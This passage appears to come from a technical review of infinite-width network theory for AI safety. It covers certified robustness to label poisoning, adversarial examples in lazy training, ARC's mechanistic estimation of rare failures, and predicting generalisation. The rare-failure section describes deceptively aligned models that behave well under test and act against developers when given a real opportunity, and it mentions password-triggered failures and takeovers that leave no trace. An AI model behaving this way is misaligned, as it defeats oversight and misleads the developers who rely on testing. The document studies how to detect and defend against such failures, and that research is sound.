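| 3 | 46.8 |
| 4 | 43.6 |
| 5 | 43.6 |
| 6 | 41.6 |
| 10 | 8.4 |

With four wrong labels, no prediction could be certified individually for any of the graph networks. Sabanayagam and colleagues found the plateau between three and six wrong labels surprising and could not explain it.

The collective calculation is slow even for such small problems, taking 4.2 hours on average and up to three days in rare cases. The number of 0-or-1 variables grows with the number of labels, and the time needed can grow exponentially.

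### Counting flips on CIFAR-10

ScaLabelCert, published in April 2026, avoids the slow program. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, proved that every α equals C, whatever the labels, if

C × (largest row sum of |Θ(xᵢ, xⱼ)| over the training examples) ≤ 1

This follows from the rules above. No α exceeds C, so under this condition label × score can't exceed 1 for any training example. No example gets past the point where its influence would start to fall, so they all keep the maximum influence. The score is then

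f(x) = C × [y₁Θ(x, x₁) + y₂Θ(x, x₂) + … + yₙΘ(x, xₙ)]

This is a weighted vote in which each training example votes for its own label, so the worst set of wrong labels is easy to find. Suppose a filter has five training examples, whose contributions to one request's score are 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2, already multiplied by C. The score is 1.4, so the chatbot refuses the request. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, which changes the score by twice that contribution. Flipping the largest one lowers the score to 0.4, and the chatbot still refuses. Flipping one of the 0.4s as well lowers it to −0.4, and the chatbot complies. The refusal is therefore certified against one wrong label but not against two.

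The count is exact because the flipped contributions must add up to more than half the original score, here 0.7, and the largest contributions reach that total with the fewest flips. The calculation only requires sorting the contributions, which is fast even for 50,000 examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues extended the method to several classes and to networks trained with squared loss. The squared-loss version needs the kernel value for every pair of training examples, or 2.5 billion values for CIFAR-10. For this reason, when they did not split up the training data, they tested this version only on distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens.

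On CIFAR-10, ScaLabelCert certified some correct predictions against up to 1,000 wrong labels, 2 per cent of the training set, but the certified classifier is very simple. A separate model, trained on images without labels, first turns each image into a list of features, which is fed to an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. Ignoring biases, the NTK of such a network is proportional to the dot product of two images' feature lists. The weighted vote then amounts to comparing an image's features with the average features of each class. The certificate covers only this last step and assumes that nobody has tampered with the images.

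Mohgaonkar and colleagues compared this result with a method by Levine and Feizi, which certified no prediction against more than 500 wrong labels. That method splits the training data into parts, trains a classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. A wrong label can affect only one classifier. If 600 classifiers vote for one of two classes and 400 for the other, changing the outcome takes at least 100 wrong labels. This guarantee covers fewer wrong labels, but it doesn't depend on a limit theorem and applies to the finite networks the developer actually trained.

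The two approaches can be combined. Levine and Feizi assume the worst case, in which one wrong label changes a classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate how many wrong labels it would take to change each classifier's vote. Using these numbers and squared loss, an ensemble of 10 infinitely wide classifiers withstood 219 wrong labels for the median correctly classified image in CIFAR-10, compared with 173 for an ensemble of 1,000. In several of their experiments, a single classifier trained on all the data did better than an ensemble.

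### From the kernel to a finite network

All three certificates are proofs about SVMs or kernel regression. To apply them to a finite network, the papers use a bound on the difference between the two outputs, based on a 2020 result by Liu, Zhu and Belkin. If m is the width of the narrowest layer, the difference is of order

ln(m)/√m

with a probability that approaches 1 as m grows. Without the unstated constant in front, this is 0.22 at a width of 1,024 and 0.076 at a width of 16,384.

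In the example with five labels, the kernel's score after the worst single flip was 0.4. If the finite network's output may differ from it by 0.5, the network's score could be as low as −0.1, and the certificate for one wrong label no longer follows. The developer could still guarantee the refusal with clean labels, because the network's score would be at least 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9. At a width of 1,024, the certificate for one wrong label holds if the unstated constant is 1 but fails if it is 2.

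Sabanayagam and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the bound for a particular network until someone works out its constants, which they call an open question. They do give a more detailed version for a network with L layers, in which the difference is of order

R^(3L+1) × ln(m) / (C × m)

where R is the largest distance the weights move during training. This version divides by m, while the main text of the same paper divides by √m. At a width of 1,024, the two differ by a factor of 32. The derivation also assumes a smooth nonlinearity, which rules out ReLU, although several of the certified networks use ReLU.

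R and C in this formula also cause problems for certificates. A certificate has to cover every dataset the attacker could produce, so R must be large enough for all of them, including those whose wrong labels are hard to fit. ScaLabelCert needs a small C, but C is in the denominator. With everything else fixed, making C ten times smaller allows ten times as much error and also makes ScaLabelCert's scores ten times smaller.

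Sabanayagam and colleagues also explain that their certificates hold in expectation over initializations, whereas a developer deploys one network trained from one set of initial weights. With squared loss, a network's random initial function can shift its final score even at infinite width.

One way to avoid all these problems is to deploy the kernel classifier itself. The certificate then applies exactly, with no assumption about width. This would be easy for ScaLabelCert's CIFAR-10 classifier, which only compares features with class averages. A developer could build a filter for requests in the same way, using features from a language model, but the filter couldn't learn new features from the labelled requests.

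### Tests on finite networks

The experiments provide little evidence about whether the certificates hold for finite networks. Gosch et al. and Sabanayagam et al. both state that all their results concern the infinite-width limit. Mohgaonkar et al. ran an experiment with finite networks, but they certified those networks with a different method, by Sosnin et al.

Sosnin and colleagues' method follows the training of the actual network. At each step, it calculates bounds on every weight that hold under any allowed poisoning, and uses them to bound the outputs. The prediction is certified if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class. The guarantee holds at any width, but the bounds loosen as training continues. For example, if each step adds 0.01 to the uncertainty about a weight, the weight could be off by 1 in either direction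 after 100 steps.

According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, these ranges become too wide to be useful after a few training steps, especially with many classes. They compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 by training a finite linear layer on the same image features for two passes through the data. ScaLabelCert certified more predictions at every setting they tried. But the two classifiers were not identical, and they were evaluating a competitor's method. ScaLabelCert's results are also for an infinite network, while the other method's are valid for the network that was trained.

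A more direct test would be to train finite networks of several widths on the worst label changes within the certified number and check whether any certified prediction changes. If one does, the certificate doesn't hold at that width. If every prediction stays the same, the developer has some evidence, but not proof, for the second premise, that the model is close to the limit.

### Small changes to the input

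An attacker who can't change the training data may still be able to alter the input. Image classifiers often misclassify adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice. A theorem about networks in the kernel regime rules out robustness to these examples.

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer and the 1/√m factor. The inputs have d coordinates and length 1. Training changes only the input weights, and each neuron's input weight vector moves by at most a constant divided by √m. For any given input, with high probability over the initial weights, a change of order 1/√d is enough to flip the prediction of every network within this distance of its initial weights, so such changes cause errors on at least 90 per cent of inputs, whatever the data. The result doesn't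 depend on the training algorithm, so it also covers adversarial training, in which developers train a network on altered inputs to make it robust.

Lazy training changes a network's random initial weights too little to remove its sensitivity to small changes in the input. A linear function with random weights illustrates this sensitivity. If each of the d weights has a size of about 1, the output at an input of length 1 is also about 1, because the terms mostly cancel. But the gradient with respect to the input is the weight vector, which has a length of about √d. For an image with 784 pixels, that length is about 28, so moving the input by 1/28, or about 0.036, can change the output by about 1.

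The theorem requires the width to lie between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). For 784 pixels, the lower limit is about 8.8 million neurons, while exp(d^0.24) is only about 141, so no width qualifies unless the constant is above about 60,000. If the constant is 1, no width qualifies until the input has about 3 million coordinates. The unknown constant weakens this negative result, just as unknown constants weaken the certificates. The theorem also doesn't cover the usual infinite-width limit, in which the input size stays fixed.

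Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that the conclusion holds more widely. They trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones, stopping if the weights left the lazy region. All the networks had a test error below 1 per cent. The smallest change that flipped a prediction shrank roughly like 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels, as the theorem predicts.

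They then used adversarial training and limited how far the weights could move. With 784 pixels and input changes of size 0.2, robust accuracy quickly fell to zero when the limit was below about 25/√m, where m is the network's width. When the limit was slightly higher, the networks withstood every attack in the test. At a width of 1,000, 25/√m is about 0.79, while each neuron's initial weight vector has a length of about 28. The weights therefore needed to move by only about 3 per cent of their initial length, but this was still further than the lazy region allows.

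A developer could face a conflict between the two kinds of protection, because poisoning certificates require a network that stays close to its kernel, while robustness to altered inputs may require one that moves away from it. The evidence for this conflict comes from small networks on an easy task, and the theorem concerns inputs that can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Chatbot users can only replace words or characters, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to their requests.

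The theorem also casts doubt on an earlier positive result. Gao and colleagues proved that adversarial training of wide networks comes close to the lowest robust training error available, and they assumed that a robust network exists in the kernel regime. Wang and colleagues suggest that this assumption may be wrong, in which case adversarial training can reach the best available network without producing a robust one.

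### Width, depth and initialization

*Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measures robustness as an average. It calculates how much a network's output changes, to first order, when the input moves in a random direction, averaged over inputs, directions and, for lazy training, initial weights. A smaller value means better average robustness.

Average and worst-case robustness can differ greatly. In the linear example with 784 pixels, the worst direction changes the output about 35 times as much as a typical random direction of the same length. A network can therefore have good average robustness and still have the weakness that Wang and colleagues describe.

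Zhu and colleagues proved upper bounds for deep ReLU networks under lazy training. The table shows these bounds per unit of perturbation, without constants, for three common weight initializations. In the table, o is the number of outputs.

| Initialization | Upper bound on the average change |
|---|---|
| LeCun | [√(L³m/d) × exp(−m/L³) + √(o/d)] × 0.71^(L−2) |
| He | √(L³m/d) × exp(−m/L³) + √(o/d) |
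| NTK | √(L³m/o) × exp(−m/L³) + 1 |

As the width grows, each bound first rises and then falls towards a constant. With He initialization, 10 layers, 784 inputs and 10 outputs, the bound peaks at about 15 at a width of 500 and falls to 0.12 at a width of 10,000. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this rise and fall could explain why earlier papers disagreed about whether width helps or harms robustness. The He and NTK bounds also grow with depth. At a width of 10,000, doubling the depth to 20 layers raises the He bound from 0.12 to about 92. These are upper bounds, so the actual sensitivity could be far lower.

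With LeCun initialization, extra layers seem to improve robustness, since each one multiplies the bound by about 0.71. But the smaller initial weights shrink the signal in every layer, which Zhu and colleagues say makes deep networks hard to train. The measure also depends on the scale of the output, so dividing a classifier's scores by 16 improves the measure 16-fold without changing any decision. To support a safety claim about decisions, the developer would have to compare the change in the score with the margin.

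Zhu and colleagues tested networks with up to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384 on handwritten digits. The measure rose and then fell with width, and depth had opposite effects under He and LeCun initialization, as the bounds suggest.

They also proved a bound for networks with one hidden layer outside the lazy regime, whose weights start very small and then change a lot. For these networks, width improves average robustness, and in the experiments they were much less sensitive than lazy ones. But the theorem covers only the early part of training and requires a width far above the square of the number of training examples, which is far more than 2.5 billion neurons for 50,000 examples. The low sensitivity could also be partly due to the networks' outputs still being close to zero early in training.

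### What the kernel reveals about fragile features

The kernel regime may help explain why networks are fragile, even if it can't make them robust. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) calculated adversarial examples from the kernel alone and found that these examples also fooled wide, lazily trained networks. One can therefore predict such networks' weaknesses from the architecture and training data before training starts. A developer could use this to find weak points early, but an attacker with the same information could find them too, without access to the model's weights.

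Tsilivis and Kempe then split the kernel's prediction into a sum of features, one for each eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. They called a feature useful if it predicts the label better than always guessing the most common one, and robust if small changes to the input can't completely destroy its accuracy. Some useful features were not robust, and standard networks rely on both robust and non-robust features.

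The robust features mostly had the largest eigenvalues, so networks in the kernel regime learn them first. For example, suppose a robust feature has an eigenvalue of 10 and a fragile one has an eigenvalue of 0.1. By the time training has removed 99 per cent of the error along the first, it has removed only about 4.5 per cent along the second. Stopping early would therefore leave out most of the fragile feature, and would also lose some accuracy. But Tsilivis and Kempe found that the robust features of a standard model are not enough on their own for robust classification.

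Robust networks appear to need a different kernel. Tsilivis and Kempe measured the empirical NTK of ordinary finite networks during adversarial training and found that it changed much faster than in standard training. The kernel gained new robust features, and its robust features carried much more weight. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that networks became robust only after leaving the lazy region.

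After this early phase, the kernel stabilized sooner than in standard training. A linear approximation starting at that point might describe the rest of training fairly well, and a developer could use it to study how the trained network responds to altered inputs.

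## Estimating rare failures from the weights

A certificate covers particular predictions, but a developer also needs to know how often a model fails across everything users might ask. The obvious method is to run the model on many sampled inputs and count the failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that if the probability of a failure is far below 1/N, a test with N samples will almost always find none, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

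The Alignment Research Center (ARC) worries most about failures that a model deliberately keeps rare. A capable model might behave well when it recognises a test, but act against its developer's wishes when it has a real opportunity. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. ARC argues that even a huge number of test inputs may not expose such a model, so ARC wants to calculate failure rates from a model's weights.

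### Mechanistic estimates

ARC has no formal definition of a "mechanistic" estimate, but it uses the term for one that follows from the structure of a computation and never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. In a June 2026 overview of ARC's research, Mike Winer illustrates the idea by asking for the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion), where each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

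Suppose someone checks 1,000 of 2³⁰ numbers and finds 520 with a score of +1 and 480 with −1. Sampling gives an estimated average score of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator might start by assuming that the scores are balanced and unrelated to each other. The 1,000 checks then give no information about the other billion numbers, and the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If the assumption were wrong, this estimate could be badly wrong too, until someone supplied the reason for the imbalance. By the same rule, 1,000 harmless answers from a chatbot are no evidence about the next one, so any confidence in the next answer has to come from analyzing the weights.

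ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any network architecture and any level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, on average over random weights. For trained networks, ARC expects the estimator to need "advice", a description of the structure that training has put into the weights. The conjecture implies, for example, that one could estimate a chess-playing network's win rate against another without having them play.

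### Cumulants

In May 2026, ARC researchers proved a version of the principle for wide random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for using the weights of one particular fully connected network to estimate its average output over random Gaussian inputs. The Gaussian process limit instead fixes the inputs and averages over the weights, but a similar argument applies. Each pre-activation in a wide random network is a weighted sum of many activations, so its distribution over random inputs is also close to a bell curve. The method starts from this approximation and adds the largest corrections, expressed as cumulants.

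The first cumulant of a random quantity is its mean, and the second is its variance, or the covariance if there are two quantities. The third cumulant of a single quantity is the average cube of its deviation from the mean, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. All cumulants from the third onwards are zero for a Gaussian.

The waiting times from the earlier rare-event calculation show how higher cumulants improve the estimate. The first four cumulants of a single exponentially distributed wait with an average of one minute are 1, 1, 2 and 6. Cumulants of independent quantities add up, so the total of 100 waits has cumulants of 100, 100, 200 and 600. The Gaussian approximation put the chance of a total above 150 minutes at 0.3 in a million, when the true chance is about 6 in a million. A standard correction that uses the third cumulant raises the estimate to 1.5 in a million. The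 next correction, which also uses the fourth, raises it to 3.5 in a million, still about 40 per cent too low.

### From one layer to the next

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, cumulant propagation, carries the cumulants through the network from input to output. The inputs have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlations. Multiplying by a weight matrix is easy because the cumulants of a weighted sum follow exactly from those of its terms, but the nonlinearity requires an approximation.

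If we treat two pre-activations as Gaussian, with mean 0, variance 1 and a covariance of 0.1, we can calculate their means and variances after ReLU exactly. Each has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. The simplest approximation of their covariance after ReLU multiplies 0.1 by ReLU's average slope, ½, once for each neuron, which gives 0.025. The exact value is 0.026. The approximation works because covariances between different neurons are small in a wide network, typically of order 1/√m, where m is the width.

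For the variance of a single neuron, the same shortcut would give 0.25 instead of 0.34, and widening the network would not correct this. Wu and colleagues therefore separately handle terms in which a neuron appears more than once. When they removed this adjustment and a related one, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider.

The user chooses K, the highest order of cumulants to track, and the mean squared error is then of order 1/mᴷ, where m is the network's width. With K = 3 and a width of 10,000, the typical error would be about one in a million if the unstated constant factor were 1. Tracking corrections to the limit can therefore be far more accurate than using the limit alone, which would need a trillion neurons per layer to reach the same error if its error were 1/√m.

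### Running time and its conditions

For a network of width m, sampling needs about 1/ε² samples to reach a typical error of ε. Each sample takes about m² operations, so the total is of order m²/ε². The best version of cumulant propagation needs about m/ε² operations. For m = 256 and ε² = 1/256³, that is about 4 billion operations, compared with 1.1 trillion for sampling, ignoring constants and depth.

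The proof of this advantage has several conditions:

- The depth stays fixed while the width grows.
- The weights are independent Gaussian random numbers.
- The nonlinearity is a polynomial, which excludes ReLU.
- ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/m², but no faster than some fixed power of 1/m.

When ε² shrinks more slowly than 1/m², Wu and colleagues prove only that their method matches sampling up to a constant factor. They expect the proof to extend to other nonlinearities. This extension would matter for safety because the probability of exceeding a threshold is the average of a step function, which isn't a polynomial.

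The theorem bounds the average error over random weights and leaves its constants unspecified, so it guarantees nothing about any individual network. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem gives no guarantee at any particular width, so they also ran experiments.

### Tests on random ReLU networks

The test networks had 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths of up to 256. Wu and colleagues measured the errors against averages over about 17 billion samples. At a width of 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. In some cases with four layers, they matched sampling's error with less than 1/100 of the computation. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4.

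These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the method often took longer to run than sampling. Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to unoptimised code.

The rare-event test estimated the probability that a neuron in the fourth hidden layer would exceed 3. Cumulant propagation with K = 3 used about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. Its relative error was under 30 per cent for probabilities of about 1.8 in a million, which is 100 times below 1/5,695. For probabilities that small, sampling with 5,695 inputs has a typical error of ten times the probability, and it would take about 6 million inputs to reduce that error to 30 per cent.

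The method outperformed the alternatives for probabilities down to about 2 in 100 million, nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695. For even rarer events, no method was much better than guessing zero. One of the alternatives fitted a Gaussian to sampled values and estimated the probability from its tail. It did worse mostly because it ignored the third and higher cumulants, as in the waiting-time example.

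A relative error of 30 per cent is an average over networks, so it doesn't bound the error for any one of them. Suppose 100 networks each had a failure rate of two in a million. The method could report zero for nine of them, be exactly right for the other 91, and still have a root-mean-square error of 30 per cent. A developer who deployed one of the nine would believe that the network never fails. Even an exact probability would apply only to inputs drawn at random, not to those chosen by an attacker.

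### Depth

Unlike the error of sampling, the error of cumulant propagation grows with depth. For a network with L hidden layers of width m, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/m)ᴷ, and their experiments roughly agree. With K = 3, doubling the depth multiplies this bound by eight, and doubling both depth and width leaves it unchanged. Whether cumulant propagation can match sampling when depth grows in proportion to width is an open problem.

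In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd offered prizes for better algorithms. Contestants could use any method, including sampling. The networks in Phase 1 had 32 layers of width 256. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then switched to 16 layers of width 1,024 to make cumulant-based methods more competitive. If the conjecture is right, this change reduces the error for K = 3 by a factor of about 500.

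*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey from August 2026, includes one team's measurements of ARC's own third-order method. The method was 46 times better than sampling at a depth of 4 but only 1.3 times better at a depth of 32, where it also became unstable. The team had more success when it estimated the average activations in the sixth layer from the weights and used them to correct a sampler's random error, which made the sampler 2.39 times better on new networks. The survey covers only methods that contestants chose to publish, and the leaders had published nothing.

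Depth may be less of a problem for language models, which are usually much wider than they are deep. But the conjecture covers only plain feedforward networks, and language models have trained weights.

### The step from random to trained networks

Low-order cumulants are enough for random networks because the higher ones shrink quickly as the width grows, but training can make specific higher-order cumulants large. Suppose nine neurons each output +1 or −1 like independent coin flips, and training has made a tenth neuron output the product of the nine. Any nine of the ten neurons are still independent, so cumulants up to the ninth order don't reveal the dependence. A method that tracks only those would predict that the product of all ten is +1 half the time, when it is always +1. Tracking every tenth-order cumulant in a layer of width 256 would take about 10²⁴ numbers.

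An estimator would need only one of those numbers if it were given the right ten neurons to look at, and the advice is meant to provide that information. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. In the "inductive step", an algorithm would update the advice after every step of gradient descent so that it continued to identify the higher-order deviations that training had made important.

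One version of the plan would describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution. For example, if training had added a strong pattern to otherwise random weights, the advice would specify the pattern, and the estimator would treat the rest as random. ARC doubts that this works exactly as stated, because a network might first scramble its own weights with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the structure could then be only in the scrambled result.

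Cryptography is another reason to follow training step by step. Most cryptographers believe that one can rewrite any program so that no efficient analysis of the code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If someone disguised a model's weights in this way, analysing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording each structure as training creates it. A developer who has only the finished weights of someone else's model couldn't do this.

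ARC eventually wants to train models to lower their estimated failure rates. In ordinary training, a model may never encounter a rare disaster and so never learn to avoid it, whereas an estimate could include its probability. In a small demonstration, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by gradient descent on a mechanistic estimate of the error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the estimate may have become less reliable as the weights stopped being random. Training on an estimate could also favour weights for which the estimate is too low, so the estimator would have to stay accurate even on weights trained to lower its estimates.

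So far, the inductive step is only a plan. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters, meant as test cases. ARC counts a model as explained when it can estimate the model's loss mechanistically. Christiano (2026) says in *Returning to ARC* that ARC can't yet do this even for the simplest networks and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. Winer concedes in an overview that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and calls continued failure on simple examples a "huge red flag".

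### The no-coincidence conjecture

The plan assumes that surprising behaviour always has an explanation that can be given as advice. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle. If a network's average output is far from the estimate that works for random networks, there should be a structural reason for the gap.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is a precise version of the principle. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn one string of 3k bits into another. Consider all inputs that end in k zeros. For k = 10 there are about a million, and if the outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of also ending in ten zeros. The expected number of such outputs would be about 1,024, and the chance of none at all would be around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. If a circuit has none, that seems unlikely to be luck. The conjecture states that some fast checking procedure accepts a short explanation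 for every circuit with this property, but accepts no explanation for 99 per cent of random circuits.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose using random neural networks instead of circuits. The rare property would be that no input in a given set produces an output whose values are all negative. For this to be a real coincidence, a random network's outputs for different inputs must be nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson show that this requires a nonlinearity whose average over a standard Gaussian is zero.

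ReLU fails this test because its average is about 0.4, and deep ReLU networks make the pre-activations of different inputs increasingly similar. Subtracting 0.4 from every activation reverses the trend, so a correlation of 0.5 between two inputs falls to 0.43 in the next layer and 0.36 in the one after. Tanh, the usual S-shaped alternative to ReLU, already has an average of zero.

The result needs very wide networks, and for most nonlinearities the width has to grow exponentially with the depth. The derivation ignores effects of order 1/m². It also averages over random weights, so it provides a baseline for the conjecture but can't be used to estimate the failure rate of a given network. According to Dunbar and Aaronson, a proof of the conjecture would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. If the conjecture is false, networks that nobody can interpret may be common.

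Even if every surprising behaviour has an explanation, finding it could be too difficult. Christiano thinks it very likely that the explanations exist, but sees a less than 50 per cent chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### Real inputs and real failures

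The inputs Wu and colleagues use follow a known formula, but no formula describes what people ask a chatbot. ARC accepts that a developer has to learn what people ask from data. Winer argues that sampling is acceptable here because training may have shaped a model to look good to its developers, whereas nobody has shaped the world to fool them. This argument doesn't cover attackers, who choose their requests to cause failures. A developer could fit a mathematical description to real requests and then analyse the model mechanistically on that description, but ARC has done little concrete work on this.

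The developer must also define the failure precisely enough to calculate its probability. Christiano suggests estimating the probability that something would look badly wrong if humans investigated. He acknowledges that this misses a takeover that leaves investigators nothing to find. A commenter on his essay objected that whether an action is aligned depends on people's intentions and circumstances, which can't be learned by analyzing a model's computation.

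For trained language models, better sampling is currently more practical. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability that a model's top choice will be a particular word or word fragment, when that probability is between about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Its method breaks the rare event into a series of less rare steps. For example, if one input in ten reaches a certain score, one in ten of those reaches a higher score, and so on for eight steps, the overall probability is 10⁻⁸. A few thousand samples per step could be enough to estimate it.

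This approach needs inputs that score partway to the failure. If a model reacts only to one exact password and not to near misses, the sampler has no intermediate scores to follow and will probably miss the password. A mechanistic estimator might find the password's effect in the weights, but ARC doesn't yet have one that works on trained language models.

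## Predicting how a network generalises beyond its training data

Some failures occur because a network has learned a wrong rule that agrees with the right rule on all the training data. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a game-playing agent that earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin is always at the end of the level. Running to the coin and running to the end of the level therefore earn the same reward, so the training data can't determine what the agent will do when the coin is somewhere else.

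A chatbot could have the same problem. It might learn to refuse dangerous requests, or it might learn to refuse only requests that contain certain words from the training examples. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that networks that perform equally well in training can compute their outputs in fundamentally different ways and generalise differently. They conclude that standard testing can't provide enough assurance for widely deployed general systems. A theory that predicts which rule a network will learn could help provide that assurance.

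### Which patterns a lazy network learns first

In the kernel regime, each pattern of training error shrinks at a speed set by its eigenvalue λ in the kernel matrix. After training time t, the share of the pattern's error that remains is

exp(−λt)

At t = 5, a pattern with λ = 1 has 0.7 per cent of its error left, and one with λ = 0.01 has 95 per cent left. The slower pattern does not reach 0.7 per cent until t = 500.

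Large eigenvalues usually belong to smooth patterns. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* computed these patterns for a small network with inputs spread evenly over an interval, and most were sine waves. Slow waves generally have larger eigenvalues than fast ones, so a lazy network learns broad trends before fine detail. Researchers call this spectral bias. According to Simon and colleagues, networks outside the kernel regime also often learn simpler functions first.

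The eigenvalues also determine how much a lazy network learns from a limited number of examples. In the standard approximation for squared loss, the share of a pattern that it learns is, on average,

λ / (λ + κ)

where κ is the number that makes the shares of all patterns add up to the number of training examples. Suppose there are 10 patterns with λ = 1 and 1,000 with λ = 0.001. With about 100 examples, κ is 0.01, and the network learns 99 per cent of each strong pattern but only 9 per cent of each weak one. It takes about 510 examples to learn half of each weak pattern. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can accurately predict the average test error of linearized networks in this way for any target function, if they account for the structure of the inputs.

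These predictions assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples, which is no longer true once someone moves the coin. But a simplified version of the coin example is easy to solve. Suppose the agent goes right if its score is positive and left if it is negative. The kernel has two features. The coin feature is +1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and the end feature does the same for the end of the level. In training the two always agree, so the score

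c₁ × coin + c₂ × end

is correct whenever c₁ + c₂ = 1. If the kernel gives the coin feature nine times the weight of the end feature, c₁ grows nine times as fast as c₂, and training stops at 0.9 and 0.1. When the coin is on the right and the end is on the left, the score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the agent goes to the coin. With the kernel weights reversed, it would go to the end of the level. More training on levels where the features agree would change nothing, because the error is already zero.

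### The kernel as an explicit prior

*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* is mainly a summary of kernel theory for alignment researchers, but it also proposes using the kernel to predict generalisation. One computes the kernel matrix Θ for the training inputs and some new inputs together. For each possible labelling of the new inputs, one adds those labels to the training labels to get a list y, and calculates

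log-probability = −½ yᵀΘ⁻¹y + constant

The prediction is the labelling to which the formula gives the highest value. For example, suppose the kernel is 1 between any photograph and itself, and 0.8 between a photograph of a husky in the snow and one of a lion in the snow. If the husky's training label is +1, yᵀΘ⁻¹y is about 1.1 when the lion's label is also +1 and 10 when it is −1. The formula therefore makes +1 about 85 times as likely as −1 for the lion. A developer could use such a comparison to check whether a network will group animals by their background.

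The post tested this on a three-layer network trained on five points, with confusing results. At one bump in the network's curve, the kernel correctly favoured a higher value, but its most likely value was about 3, far above the curve. At another bump, it favoured the wrong direction. The post gives a misunderstanding of the theory or an error in the code as the suspected cause, so this is weak evidence against the kernel itself.

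They also concede that a question like "is this network deceptive?" is very hard to express in terms of sine waves. In the coin example, both rules were already features of the kernel. For a language model, a developer could list the answers a deceptive model would give to particular requests and calculate the probability of those answers, but this would cover only the listed requests.

### Does gradient descent sample from a prior?

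Alignment researchers were discussing infinite-width theory by 2019. They hoped understanding which functions networks favour would eventually help developers choose safer kinds of model and monitor what those models learn. Kernels seemed to explain much of networks' success, since the exact kernel of one convolutional network came fairly close to the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. But kernels had not been tested on much harder tasks, where the part they did not explain might matter more.

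In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) claim that gradient descent arrives at each function about as often as one would by repeatedly drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that classify every training example correctly. Suppose only three functions fit the data, and random weights produce them with probabilities of 8, 1.5 and 0.5 in a million. Of the networks kept, 80, 15 and 5 per cent would then compute each function respectively. If the claim is right, the distribution of functions that random weights produce, called the prior, largely predicts what a network will learn.

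To test this, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of width 1,024 to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They repeated the training a million times with different initial weights and the same 10,000 images. They treated two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, so about 10³⁰ functions were possible. Random weights would almost never fit all 10,000 training images, so they used the Gaussian process limit to estimate the result of random sampling.

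The trained networks and the Gaussian process samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7 per cent of the networks and 99.96 per cent of the samples. For the most common functions, the probabilities under the two methods were typically within a factor of ten of each other. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations between these probabilities with other optimizers, and on clothing images and film reviews.

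The agreement was much weaker when they replaced 20 per cent of the training labels with random ones. The functions that both methods found then made up 99.3 per cent of the Gaussian process samples but only 24.3 per cent of the trained networks. The average test error was 5.8 per cent for the Gaussian process and 13.4 per cent for the networks. A developer whose human labellers make many mistakes therefore can't assume that the prior predicts the outcome of training. Even with clean labels, the functions found with the NTK covered only 65.8 per cent of trained networks, so the agreement also depends on the choice of infinite-width theory.

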